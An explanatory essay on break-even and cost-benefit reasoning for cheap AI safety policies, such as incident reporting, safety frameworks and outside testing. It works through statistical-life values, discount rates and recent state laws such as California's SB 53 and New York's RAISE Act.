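# Cost-benefit reasoning for low-cost AI policies when the size of the catastrophic risk is uncertain

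## What exactly is being decided?

Cost-benefit reasoning about artificial intelligence (AI) policy means working out whether a law or spending programme on AI is worth its cost. This is hard for policies meant to prevent a catastrophe. Some researchers think advanced AI systems could kill a very large number of people, for instance by escaping their developers' control or by helping someone make a biological weapon. Others think the danger is remote. No AI catastrophe has happened yet, so nobody can estimate how often one would occur from past records, as an insurer can with house fires. Governments have to set policy in the meantime, and some of the available measures cost very little compared with the harm at stake.

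Catastrophic risk is the probability that an event will kill a very large number of people within a stated period. The threshold for deaths varies between papers. In *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, Phillips-Robins (2022) counts threats that could kill at least tens of millions, while in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley count only events that kill at least 5 billion. A percentage is therefore hard to interpret unless both the threshold and the period are given.

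### The three options

Phillips-Robins pictures an official who hears from some experts that a new technology could be catastrophic, while others doubt that disaster is possible. She can do nothing, ban the technology, or look for limits short of a ban. For AI, a government has roughly three options: no new policy, a low-cost measure, or a costly one such as halting the development of more capable systems.

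Doing nothing is a decision, though it may not feel like one. It saves money today and leaves the risk unchanged. Phillips-Robins points out that a pedestrian at a crosswalk can cross or wait but cannot choose not to decide. He thinks policymakers commonly ignore risks of this kind, partly because voters do not reward politicians for spending money now to guard against a disaster half a century away.

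A halt to AI development, by contrast, would be very costly. Shulman and Thornley's examples of extremely costly government policies include slowing down dangerous technologies by paying researchers large salaries to do other things. They add that very cautious regulation could deprive people of new consumer goods and cures for diseases. A halt might still be worth it, but that depends on how high the risk is.

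The cheap measures are less dramatic:

- A law on published safety plans makes developers tell the public how they test their most capable systems for dangerous abilities, and what they will do if they find any.
- Under incident reporting, developers notify a government office when a system causes serious harm or comes close to it, so that others can look for the same fault.
- Whistleblower protection stops a company from punishing employees who warn the authorities about a danger.
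- Outside testing brings in people with no stake in the product to examine a system, ideally before its release.
- With its own evaluation staff, a government can test systems itself and judge what companies tell it.
- Safety research grants pay scientists to find ways of making AI systems do what people intend, or of understanding what goes on inside them.

Most of these policies provide information, which reduces the risk only if someone acts on it. Research grants work more directly, but they can also produce nothing useful. Actual laws also differ in cost, so "cheap" is a provisional label for all six.

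### Adding up costs and benefits

In cost-benefit analysis, an analyst lists a policy's good and bad effects, puts a money value on each, weights it by its probability, and compares the total benefits with the total costs. Phillips-Robins distinguishes this from cost-effectiveness analysis, in which an agency starts from a fixed target, such as a level of emissions, and looks for the cheapest way to reach it. Because cost-effectiveness analysis requires a target that has already been chosen, cost-benefit analysis is the more natural tool for deciding whether to act at all.

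The probability-weighted sum is the expected value. A 1-in-100 chance of losing $1 million has an expected cost of $10,000, although nobody who takes the gamble will ever lose exactly $10,000. Governments take a great many gambles of this sort, on roads, medicines and flood walls, and over many gambles the results tend towards the average. (This reason has less force for a catastrophe that can happen only once.)

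To compare deaths with dollars, agencies use the value of a statistical life. As Shulman and Thornley explain, researchers estimate this from what people will pay for a small cut in their own risk of dying this year, often 1 in 10,000. They survey people, or they observe what people spend on bike helmets and smoke alarms and how much extra employers pay for dangerous work. Suppose people would pay an average of $1,420 for a 1 in 10,000 cut. Ten thousand people would then together pay $14.2 million for a change that prevents, on average, one death among them. That is the current American figure for analyses with 2025 as their base year, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021). Because the method values small changes in risk, it suits catastrophes better than it may seem to. A policy that cuts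 the chance of disaster by a thousandth of a percentage point also changes each citizen's own chance of dying by a very small amount.

Costs often come early and benefits late, so analysts discount future sums by a fixed percentage for every year of waiting. They do this because the money could earn a return elsewhere in the meantime and because people prefer good things sooner. A benefit of $100 ten years away counts as $51 today at a rate of 7% a year, and as $74 at 3%. Shulman and Thornley report that the White House office that reviews regulations has agencies calculate at both rates. The instructions behind that practice are in a 2003 document called Circular A-4, which was replaced in 2023 and came back into force in February 2025, according to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*, which accompanies the February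 2026 edition of the British government's appraisal manual, sets Britain's rate at 3.5% after inflation. For harm that might come within a decade, discounting at any of these rates removes at most about half the benefit of preventing it. That is not trivial, but people disagree about the risk itself by far more than a factor of two.

### A road barrier in numbers

A highway agency is deciding whether to install a cable barrier along a particular ten miles of divided highway. The barrier would run along the median, the strip between the two directions of traffic, and stop most cars that would otherwise cross into oncoming traffic. Mitran, Sun and Ahmed (2023), in *Safety Effectiveness of Cable Median Barriers in Louisiana*, report that cross-median crashes are fewer than 5% of crashes on divided interstates, but that almost 30% of them kill or incapacitate someone.

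*In-Service Performance Evaluation of Median Cable Barriers in Iowa* (2018), from Iowa State University's Center for Transportation Research and Education, put installation at $80,803 a mile and repairs at about $1,393 per crash. Stretches with barriers had 61.6% fewer fatal crashes than the stretches without them. The rest of the example is invented. Suppose that without a barrier these ten miles have a 5% chance each year of a crash that kills one person, and that drivers would hit a barrier there ten times a year.

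The barrier cuts the 5% yearly chance of a death by 61.6%, or 3.08 percentage points. At $14.2 million per statistical life, that reduction is worth about $437,000 a year, or $4.6 million over twenty years at a 7% discount rate. Installation costs $808,000 and twenty years of repairs cost about $148,000 at the same rate, for a total of $956,000. The benefits are 4.8 times the costs, or 6.4 times at a 3% discount rate.

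The barrier easily passes the cost-benefit test, even though there is about a 53% chance that it will prevent no deaths in its twenty years. An agency that judged each barrier by whether it had visibly saved a life would wrongly conclude that more than half of them were a waste.

This sum leaves out both costs and benefits. In Iowa, crashes with only property damage rose by 108.3%, probably because the cables stand close to the traffic and cars clip them. A full account has to count those crashes as a cost and the serious injuries the barrier prevents as a benefit. The Iowa researchers calculated a benefit-cost ratio of 16.08, using the state's own crash costs, a 4% discount rate and a twenty-year life.

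### Baseline risk, efficacy and risk reduction

The barrier sum contains three quantities that people often run together when they argue about AI. Baseline risk is the probability of the bad event if the government does not adopt the policy, here 5% a year. Efficacy is the share of that risk which the policy removes, here 61.6%. Risk reduction is the resulting fall in probability, 3.08 percentage points, and it is the product of the other two:

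risk reduction = baseline risk × efficacy

Only the risk reduction counts as a benefit. Shulman and Thornley imagine an enormous set of worlds that differ only in what people in this world are uncertain about. Among 100,000 such worlds, someone who puts the baseline risk at 10% expects a catastrophe in 10,000, and if a reporting law has an efficacy of 0.01%, it averts one. Someone who puts the baseline risk at 0.1% expects a catastrophe in only 100, and if the law has an efficacy of 1%, it also averts one. Their estimates of the baseline risk differ by a factor of 100, but on their own assumptions they have equally strong reasons to support the law.

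| Baseline risk | Efficacy | Risk reduction | As odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01% | 0.001 percentage points | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.001 percentage points | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 1% | 0.1 percentage points | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.00001 percentage points | 1 in 10 million |

The last two rows are less reassuring. If both the baseline risk and the efficacy are uncertain by a factor of 100, their product is uncertain by a factor of 10,000. The size of the risk still matters, because halving it halves the benefit for any fixed efficacy.

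The plausibility of Shulman and Thornley's estimated risk reduction depends on the baseline risk. They put the risk of a global catastrophe from nuclear war, engineered pandemics or AI at about 1.85% over a decade, and they claim that a package of measures against all three would lower it by at least 0.1 percentage points. This implies that the package removes about 5% of the risk. Their benefit calculation uses the 0.1 points, not the 1.85%, so lowering the baseline does not by itself change the result. But if the baseline were a tenth as large, the package would have to remove 54% of the risk to achieve the same 0.1-point reduction, which is much harder to believe.

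Whether a policy is worth its cost can depend on how well it works, even when the risk without it is well known. The US Department of Transportation's *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026), a training presentation for grant applicants, describes a hypothetical $50 million project to improve some railway track and separate the road from the rails at a crossing where seven people died in ten years. The benefits are 1.4 times the costs, on the simplifying assumption that the project prevents every future death there. If it prevented only 60% of them, the ratio would fall to about 0.86 and the project would fail the cost-benefit test.

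The size of the risk and the policy's efficacy may also be connected. Suppose there is an even chance that AI is very dangerous (10%) and reporting rules cannot reduce the risk, and an even chance that it is only slightly dangerous (0.1%) and the rules remove 1% of the risk. Multiplying the average risk by the average efficacy gives a reduction of about 0.025 percentage points. The correct figure is 0.0005 points, about fifty times smaller, because the rules work only if the risk is small. Anyone who combines a high risk estimate from one source with an optimistic efficacy estimate from another can make this mistake without noticing.

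"This policy cuts the risk by 1%" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the policy removes 1% of the existing risk (an efficacy of 1%) or that it lowers the risk by one percentage point. If the baseline risk is 10%, the first reading brings it down to 9.9% and the second to 9%, a tenfold difference in the reduction.

Finally, a policy's efficacy is measured against what would have happened without it, which may differ from what happened before it. *Safety and Economic Evaluation of Median Cable Barriers*, a study of Tennessee roads, found that fatal crashes fell 81% after barriers went up, from 133 to 25, but safer cars or better policing could explain part of such a drop. In Iowa, a simple before-and-after count gave a drop of 68.7%, while the comparison across stretches of road gave 61.6%. The US Department of Transportation tells applicants to allow for changes that would occur even without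 the project. If most large AI developers would publish safety plans anyway, the benefits of a law requiring such plans come only from making the remaining companies publish them and from preventing the others from weakening theirs later.

### Cheap for whom?

"Low-cost" has no fixed meaning in dollars. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion over a decade for AI safety and governance work. That sum would bankrupt most companies but comes to about $30 per American. Whether it is cheap depends on what it achieves, since even a $10 million office is expensive if it changes nothing.

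Whether a policy is low-cost also depends on whose costs are counted. Taxpayers fund research grants and government evaluators. Developers pay for safety plans and outside tests, and may pass the expense on to their customers, while users lose out if testing delays something useful. The Department of Transportation has applicants count all the costs of a project "regardless of funding source", and AI policies should be assessed the same way, because a rule that costs the treasury nothing can still be costly to others. There is also opportunity cost, which is what the same money, staff or attention would have achieved elsewhere, such as the faults an engineer could have fixed during a month spent on compliance documents.

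Whether a policy is worth its cost can depend on whether countries share that cost. Shulman and Thornley consider a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk of global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points over a decade. On their conservative assumptions, this is too expensive for the United States to pay for alone, but worthwhile for a group of countries that split the cost, because it makes people in all of them safer.

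The decision is whether the difference a policy makes justifies its total cost to everyone affected. The size of the risk matters only through its effect on that difference. An analyst can calculate the smallest risk reduction that would justify the cost without first settling how large the risk is. But the analyst still has to judge whether the policy achieves that reduction, which depends on the baseline risk multiplied by the policy's efficacy, and the efficacy may be just as uncertain as the risk. For a very low-cost measure, the required reduction may be so small that almost any serious estimate exceeds it, or the combined uncertainty about risk and efficacy may be so wide that nobody can tell whether the measure is justified.

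## How much must a cheap policy reduce the risk to repay its cost?

A policy repays its cost if the lives it saves, on average, are worth at least as much as the policy costs. The break-even risk reduction is the drop in the probability of catastrophe that makes the two equal.

Suppose a policy lowers the chance of a catastrophe by some small amount. Multiply that amount by the population and by the share of people the catastrophe would kill, and the result is the number of deaths the policy prevents on average. Multiply again by the value of a statistical life to turn deaths into money, and by a discount factor to bring the later benefit down to its value today (0.51 for a benefit ten years away at 7% a year). Setting the result equal to the cost and solving for the risk reduction gives:

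break-even risk reduction = cost ÷ (population × share killed × value of a statistical life × discount factor)

To break even, a policy that costs ten times as much must reduce the risk by ten times as much. The sum in brackets is the present value of all the deaths in the catastrophe. The break-even figures are so small because this sum is enormous for a country the size of the United States.

### A $400 billion package

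Shulman and Thornley instead assume a risk reduction and check whether it is worth more than it costs. Their package would fund ten years of American measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, including prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, stronger nuclear inspections, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

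On their cautious inputs the calculation has four steps:

1. The world's population should stay below 9 billion until 2035, so a catastrophe at their threshold of 5 billion deaths kills at least five-ninths of everyone. Shulman and Thornley assume that Americans run the same risk as everybody else.
2. A cut of 0.1 points in the chance of the event therefore cuts each American's chance of dying in it by about 0.055 points. Across 330 million people, that prevents 181,500 deaths on average.
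3. At $7 million per statistical life, the bottom of the range that the Department of Transportation used for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. The government pays the whole cost at the start, and the whole benefit arrives ten years later. Discounting at 7% a year reduces $1.27 trillion to $646 billion.

The benefits are then 1.6 times the cost, and the package would break even if it reduced the risk by 0.062 percentage points, or about 1 in 1,600. The assumption about timing is unfavorable to the package. If costs and benefits were both spread evenly over the decade, discounting would reduce them by the same proportion, and the benefits would be about 3.2 times the cost.

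Shulman and Thornley think other inputs are more reasonable, and with those the ratio rises above 20:

| | Cautious inputs | Preferred inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Risk reduction | 0.1 points | 0.5 points |
| Value of a statistical life | $7 million | $11.8 million |
| Discount rate | 7% | 3% |
| Benefit | $646 billion | $8.05 trillion |
| Cost | $400 billion | $400 billion |
| Benefit ÷ cost | 1.6 | 20 |

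Much of that jump comes from the larger risk reduction rather than from the economic inputs. With the higher value of life and the lower discount rate, but still with 0.1 points, the ratio would be about 4. The larger risk reduction supplies the remaining factor of five, and Shulman and Thornley present it as their own judgement. The 0.1 points is a judgement too. They write that a full defence would not fit in the chapter, so they offer their imagined set of worlds instead and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one world in every thousand. They call this a low bar, and it may be. But if the true figure were 0.05 points, the package would not repay its cost on the cautious inputs, and the chapter contains no model that would help a reader choose between 0.05 and 0.1.

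This result also doesn't show that AI policy passes on its own, which would take a separate calculation. The items Shulman and Thornley list add up to $319.6 billion, of which about $300 billion is for pandemics and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. Shulman and Thornley do not divide the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk among the three dangers. The pandemic measures might account for nearly all of it, in which case the package would pass even if the AI spending achieved nothing.

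### A $1 billion AI policy

With the cautious inputs, the deaths of five-ninths of 330 million people, at $7 million each, come to about $1,280 trillion, or roughly $650 trillion after discounting. An AI policy whose full cost to everyone affected is $1 billion would break even if it reduced the risk by $1 billion divided by $650 trillion, which is about 1.5 in a million, or 1 in 650,000. The full $10 billion that Shulman and Thornley allow for AI would require a reduction of 15 in a million. They also mention $20 million in AI safety grants from the National Science Foundation, an American research funder, which would break even with a reduction of only about 1 in 32 million.

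A cost of $1 billion is about $3 for each American. To break even, the policy must lower each American's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe during the decade by a little under 1 in a million.

Dividing the break-even risk reduction by the baseline risk gives the efficacy that the policy needs:

| Baseline risk over the decade | Efficacy needed, $100 million policy | Efficacy needed, $1 billion policy | Efficacy needed, $10 billion policy |
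|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0015% | 0.015% | 0.15% |
| 0.1% | 0.015% | 0.15% | 1.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.15% | 1.5% | 15% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.5% | 15% | impossible |
| 1 in a million | 15% | impossible | impossible |

The top row is close to the figure for AI that Shulman and Thornley include in their total. They take it from the philosopher Toby Ord, whose disputed estimate of 10% over a century is about 1% a decade if the risk is constant.

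Someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 1 in 10,000 should both support a $1 billion policy if they think it would remove 2% of whatever risk there is. Their estimates differ by a factor of a hundred, but a more precise estimate within that range would not change the decision.

If the risk is 1 in 100,000, the policy has to remove 15% of it to repay its $1 billion cost, which is a lot to expect of a reporting law. If the risk is 1 in a million, even removing it entirely would be worth only about $650 million, less than the policy costs. On these inputs, a sceptic who puts the risk that low is right to oppose the policy. Pointing to the billions of lives at stake does not answer her, because the calculation already counts the American lives.

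This floor depends somewhat on the economic inputs. With the current American figure of $14.2 million per statistical life and a 3% discount rate, the $1 billion policy breaks even if it reduces the risk by about 0.5 in a million. In the bottom row, that would require an efficacy of about 52%, which is implausible for most policies but no longer impossible. These inputs change the threshold by a factor of three, far less than the 10,000-fold range of baseline risks in the table.

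Some policies fall short of even 0.015% efficacy. Incident reporting has zero efficacy if companies file reports that nobody reads, and a rule that drew safety staff away from more useful work could have negative efficacy.

The right figure to compare with a policy's break-even threshold is its average risk reduction over all the possibilities, including the unlikely ones in which the policy matters a great deal. In *Breaking Bad*, the legal scholar Daniel Farber (2014) warns against deciding solely on whether the harm is more likely than not to exceed the break-even point. Suppose the $1 billion policy has a 90% chance of doing nothing and a 10% chance of lowering the risk by 1 in 10,000. Its average reduction is 1 in 100,000, more than six times what it needs to break even, but an official who looked only at the most likely outcome would reject it.

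### Is a death in a catastrophe worth the same as a death on the road?

Economists derive the value of a statistical life from small risks that people run separately, such as a fall from scaffolding. An AI catastrophe would kill a large part of the population at once, so one could reasonably doubt that the same value applies.

The case for using the price people put on small everyday risks of death is that a cheap policy changes each person's own chance of death only slightly, and by the same amount whether or not their neighbours would die too. If people care about their own survival, and the government acts on what they would pay for it, the same price applies to a catastrophe.

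The formula does not carry over to large reductions in risk. The $1,280 trillion for all the American deaths comes from multiplying up the price people put on a very small reduction, and nobody could pay it, since it is dozens of times what the country produces in a year. If a policy lowered the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, the formula would value it at about $389,000 per American before discounting, which is more than most people could pay. For reductions of that size, the formula overstates what people would give up. It is most reliable for cheap policies with small effects, but even there it assumes that the amount people would pay shrinks in exact proportion to the reduction in risk. That may not hold here, because the change is over a hundred times smaller than the 1 in 10,000 that researchers often study.

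Other considerations suggest that $7 million is too low. A catastrophe that killed five-ninths of a country's people might also destroy its hospitals, farms and government, which 10,000 deaths in separate accidents would not do, and the calculation omits the survivors' suffering. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the British Treasury have also both recommended a higher value for cancer risks than for accident risks, because cancer is a worse way to die, and Shulman and Thornley suggest that the same holds for nuclear winter and engineered plagues. This argument is weaker for AI, since nobody knows how people would die.

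A health economist might instead use a lower value. Medical programmes often measure benefits in quality-adjusted life-years, each equal to one year of life in full health, and American researchers often cite $50,000 as the most that such a year should cost. Shulman and Thornley object that this figure has not changed since the mid-1990s and that inflation and growth alone would bring it above $100,000. At $100,000 per year, their 0.1-point reduction is worth $412 billion, which only just covers the cost of the package. At $50,000, it is worth half that, and the package as a whole does not repay its cost unless it reduces the risk by more than 0.1 points. The $1 billion AI policy needs a much smaller reduction, although its break-even point rises to 2.4 in a million at $100,000 per year and 4.9 in a million at $50,000.

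The choice of whose lives to count matters about as much. Shulman and Thornley calculate that about 80% of the American life-years saved by averting a catastrophe in 2035 would belong to people already alive in 2025. Counting only those people raises the AI policy's break-even point to 1.9 in a million. All these calculations exclude the roughly 4.8 billion non-Americans who would die in a catastrophe of this size, and any value in the existence of future generations. Including either would lower the break-even point.

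A $1 billion policy that exactly breaks even on the cautious inputs prevents about 280 American deaths on average. A road programme with the same average would save close to that number of people. The AI policy would almost certainly save nobody, but it would have a 1 in 650,000 chance of saving 183 million. The two programmes have the same expected value, whatever price is put on a life. Whether a government should value them equally when the probability is this small depends on whether expected value is the right standard for such cases.

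### What smaller disasters add

So far the calculation counts only one benefit, a lower chance of an event that kills billions. The same measures might also prevent smaller disasters, such as an AI-assisted attack on a power grid or a hospital system. For each size of disaster, an analyst multiplies the reduction in its probability by the number of deaths it would cause and the value of each life, discounts the result, and adds it to the total.

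An event that killed 100,000 Americans would cost about $356 billion on the cautious inputs. If the $1 billion policy lowered the chance of such an event by 0.1 percentage points, the benefit would be $356 million. The policy would then repay its cost if it also lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by 1 in a million, instead of 1.5 in a million. To repay its cost only by preventing an event that killed 1,000 Americans, the policy would have to lower the chance of that event by 28 percentage points. Smaller disasters therefore add much to the policy's benefit only if they are likely and the policy is good at preventing them.

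This approach gives a stronger argument about pandemics than about global catastrophe, because it doesn't require guessing the probability of an unprecedented event. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. At that cost, lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth up to $32 billion a year to the country. The world has seen about one pandemic this bad per century, a yearly chance of about 1%, so the measures would have to remove a fifth of the risk. Shulman and Thornley think this is easily achievable, and their pandemic measures cost less than $32 billion a year.

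We cannot use it for AI policy, because there is no century of AI disasters to count. The damage figure is still useful. On the cautious inputs, an AI disaster that cost as much as COVID-19 would do about one-eightieth of the damage of the global catastrophe. To repay $1 billion by preventing such a disaster, a policy would have to lower its probability over the decade by about 1 in 8,000. That is a much larger reduction than 1 in 650,000, but some people who find billions of deaths far-fetched may find it easier to believe that a policy would achieve it.

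### Break-even analysis in American regulation

Government agencies used break-even analysis long before anyone applied it to AI. Farber describes its use by American regulators as widespread and cites the many examples the legal scholar Cass Sunstein collected for a 2014 lecture. Sunstein, who had by then run the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews regulations, recommends the method when an agency cannot estimate a rule's benefits but can put an upper or lower bound on them. The agency can go ahead if even the lower bound exceeds the cost, and should stop if the upper bound falls short of it.

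The unknown in a break-even calculation can be the value of what the rule protects, as well as a probability. Farber discusses an official analysis of the American regulations on prison rape, which assigned a money value of $310,000 or $480,000 to a forcible rape of an adult prisoner. At those values, a rule costing $100 million a year (an invented figure) would have to prevent between about 210 and 320 such rapes a year to repay its cost. Farber sees no particular reason to trust the values, and points out that they imply a person would accept an extra 1 in 100 chance of rape each year for a pay rise of about $4,000. Any doubt about the values is also a doubt about the break-even figure. For AI policies, the money value of a life is more certain, and most of the doubt is about the probability of catastrophe and the policy's efficacy.

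Circular A-4 contains the instructions for American agencies from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which includes OIRA. In the 2003 version, OMB advises agencies to consider what it calls a threshold analysis, so that decision-makers can judge how much a rule's unmeasured effects might matter. Farber reads this as one aid among several. OMB does not tell agencies to adopt or reject a rule based on its result. According to Farber, Sunstein goes further and would let the break-even test decide nearly every case in which uncertainty prevents a full count of costs and benefits.

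Farber doubts that break-even analysis deserves so much authority. Agencies use it when they know too little to give a single estimate, and he questions whether they can then give reliable bounds. They may leave unlikely disasters out of the range. His examples are officials who did not foresee that terrorists might use airliners as weapons, that a deep-water oil rig might blow out, or that a tsunami might cause a nuclear meltdown. Years without an accident reinforce this tendency. He also worries that the method's simplicity gives people undue confidence in what is still a subjective decision.

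These objections apply to AI, where the record contains only years without a catastrophe. They are strongest when the threshold lies within the range of serious estimates, because the answer then depends on the chosen bounds. When a policy is so cheap that its threshold lies far below most of the range, a careless upper bound does little harm, but rounding a small risk down to zero still gives the wrong answer.

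The 2003 version of Circular A-4 is still in force. In an executive order, the White House (2025) directed OMB to restore it in place of the 2023 version, and the White House list of OMB memoranda shows no further change to the circular up to late June 2026. The Environmental Data & Governance Initiative, an advocacy group, reports in *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* that experts think the law required a peer review of the change, and that no review had taken place nearly ten months after the order.

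Circular A-4 covers regulations, such as a rule on incident reporting. Spending programmes, such as research grants and a government testing office, come under a companion document, Circular A-94. OMB's director restored the 1992 version of Circular A-94 in April 2025 (Vought, 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*).

Passing a break-even test does not guarantee that a rule will be adopted. The order that brought back the old circular also requires agencies to find ten existing regulations to remove for each new one. The accounts described in OIRA's *Accounting Methods under EO 14192* track costs and cost savings, so an AI rule with a large safety benefit would still be recorded as a cost. Some agencies are also moving away from putting a money value on lives. According to Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), the EPA announced in January 2026 that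 it would stop putting a money value on the health benefits of cleaner air while it looked for other techniques, arguing that the figures implied more certainty than was justified. Break-even analysis partly meets that complaint, because the agency does not have to claim to know the size of the benefit, but it still needs a money value for each death.

For harm expected within ten years, the change of circular makes little difference to how much the policy must reduce the risk. At the 2023 version's default discount rate of 2%, the $1 billion AI policy broke even if it reduced the risk by just under 1 in a million. At the 2003 version's rates of 3% and 7%, the required reductions are about 1 and 1.5 in a million. The rate matters far more for a catastrophe fifty years away, where a policy would have to reduce the risk by about eleven times as much at 7% as at 2%.

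## How low are the costs in practice?

The break-even calculations assumed a cost for each AI policy. Several of the cheap measures are now law, so those assumptions can be checked. Governments spend little on these measures, but it is much harder to find out how much developers spend. The largest cost may be a delay in useful products, which doesn't appear in any budget.

### What the laws require

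Three American states have passed laws on frontier models, the largest and most capable general-purpose AI systems. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) came first and has been in force since January 2026. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) calls the law's approach "very light-touch". The law covers anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 calculations (a hundred trillion trillion). These developers must publish basic information about each new model, report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and leave their safety staff free to warn the authorities.

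Large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, follow that framework, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. "Catastrophic" here means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage, which is a far lower threshold than Shulman and Thornley's 5 billion deaths.

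New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The final text, from the New York State Senate, has the same size thresholds as California's law and requires much the same documents. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must also register with a new state office and pay for its work.

Illinois's SB 315 resembles the other two laws, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains, but it also requires large developers to undergo an annual independent audit. The law takes effect in January 2027, and the framework and audit duties follow in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

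The European Union's AI Act covers more developers. Developers who put a general-purpose model on the European market must document it, publish a summary of its training data, and have a copyright policy. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses a "systemic risk". Developers of these models must also test for and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure.

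### What governments spend

California has the best official figures. The state's Department of Justice expected to spend about $1.1 million in fiscal year 2025–26 and $2 million a year after that, on eight staff and outside consultants. Another agency estimated that planning CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for researchers, would cost $2.5 million. Together, these costs come to about $22 million over ten years. With the cautious inputs from the break-even calculation, the law would be worth this cost if it lowered the risk of a global catastrophe by 1 in 30 million.

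However, these estimates are for an earlier version of the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) published them in August, when the bill still required annual audits starting in 2030 and sent incident reports to the Attorney General. Lawmakers then dropped the audits and redirected the reports to the Office of Emergency Services. The California Senate Rules Committee (2025) repeated the August figures in its September analysis and gave no separate figure for the Office of Emergency Services. Both committees also list costs they could not estimate, including whistleblower cases and the cost of running CalCompute if the University of California builds it. CalCompute could become the expensive part of the bill, but it is a research facility that the state could drop without changing the safety rules.

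New York will bill its office's costs to the large developers. The act doesn't specify an amount, and the office is still small. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported its first full-time hire in September 2026. If the office eventually cost $20 million a year, ten times the Californian estimate, and only four developers split the bill equally, each would pay $5 million, or 1% of the smallest revenue that makes a developer "large". The charge transfers the cost from taxpayers to developers, so adding it to the office's budget would count the same salaries twice. Fines are also transfers, because the state receives what the company pays.

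Public testing of AI systems costs more than reading reports about them. New York's governor has launched a centre at Binghamton University that will evaluate advanced systems and help review companies' frameworks. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the centre is backed by $55 million in donations and capital. That sum isn't an annual budget, and it may not cover salaries, since capital usually pays for buildings and equipment. Even at several times that sum, the centre would cost less than the $1 billion policy.

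### What developers spend

The Californian committees estimated the state's costs but not the developers'. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act doesn't estimate the cost of separate duties for general-purpose models, because the original proposal had none. The first audits in Illinois are still more than a year away, so their actual cost isn't known yet. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the audit a significant new obligation, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) counts it among the law's most burdensome parts. Both firms advise companies on compliance, which gives them some reason to stress the burden.

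The extra cost appears modest. In the RAISE Act's findings, New York's legislature states that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily. Both New York and California accept a model's existing technical documentation instead of a separate report if it contains the required information. Three of the four kinds of incident that developers must report involve actual harm, so reports should be rare. But anything companies already do voluntarily should be subtracted from the law's benefit as well as its cost.

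Vague wording in a law can be expensive because companies pay lawyers to interpret it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of New York's frontier AI law in December 2025, she objected that its broad duties were not specific enough. The amendments brought it closer to California's law.

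Differences between states also add some cost. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* describes the act as yet another distinct state standard, at odds with the Trump administration's wish for a single federal one, but Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three state laws similar enough to form a national standard in practice. Davis Wright Tremaine's view seems closer to the truth for the framework, because a company can publish much the same document for all three states. For incident reports, a company can plan around the shortest deadline. New York and California can also accept reports made under an equivalent federal rule, if one ever exists.

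Even without a figure for compliance costs, we can estimate how high they would have to be for the laws to stop being worthwhile. A sceptic might put the risk of a global catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 over the decade and think the laws would remove 1% of it. On the cautious inputs, that reduction is worth about $650 million, or $65 million a year. If there are ten large developers, each could spend up to $6.5 million a year before the costs outweighed the benefit. That is 1.3% of revenue for a developer that only just counts as large. It is also small compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars such companies spend training their most advanced models, according to the office of SB 53's author.

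But a law can cost a small share of revenue and still fail the cost-benefit test. A big company could easily spend $10 million a year on audits, lawyers and reports. If all ten developers did so, the sceptic should oppose the laws, because the sceptic's ceiling is $6.5 million per developer. For someone who puts the risk at 1%, the ceiling is $650 million per developer. Paperwork could not plausibly cost anywhere near that much, so the missing estimate matters mainly to people who think the risk is low.

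### What a week's delay would cost

Suppose, using invented figures, that a rule costs the industry a one-time $50 million in paperwork and delays a new generation of products by a week. If those products are worth $100 billion a year to the people who use them, the delay costs $100 billion ÷ 52, or about $1.9 billion, which is nearly forty times the cost of the paperwork. A delay of less than four and a half hours would cost as much as the paperwork.

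The delay can cause deaths as well as lost income. If one of the products is a medical tool that would save 10,000 people a year, a week's delay means about 190 deaths, a loss of $2.7 billion at the current US value of a statistical life.

Counting only compliance spending would therefore badly understate the cost. But the $100 billion should include only the value that the new products add to what people already have. If last year's models already provide nine-tenths of the $100 billion, a week's delay costs about $190 million. The estimate should also count only delay that the rule caused, since companies hold back releases for many reasons and some would have run the same tests anyway.

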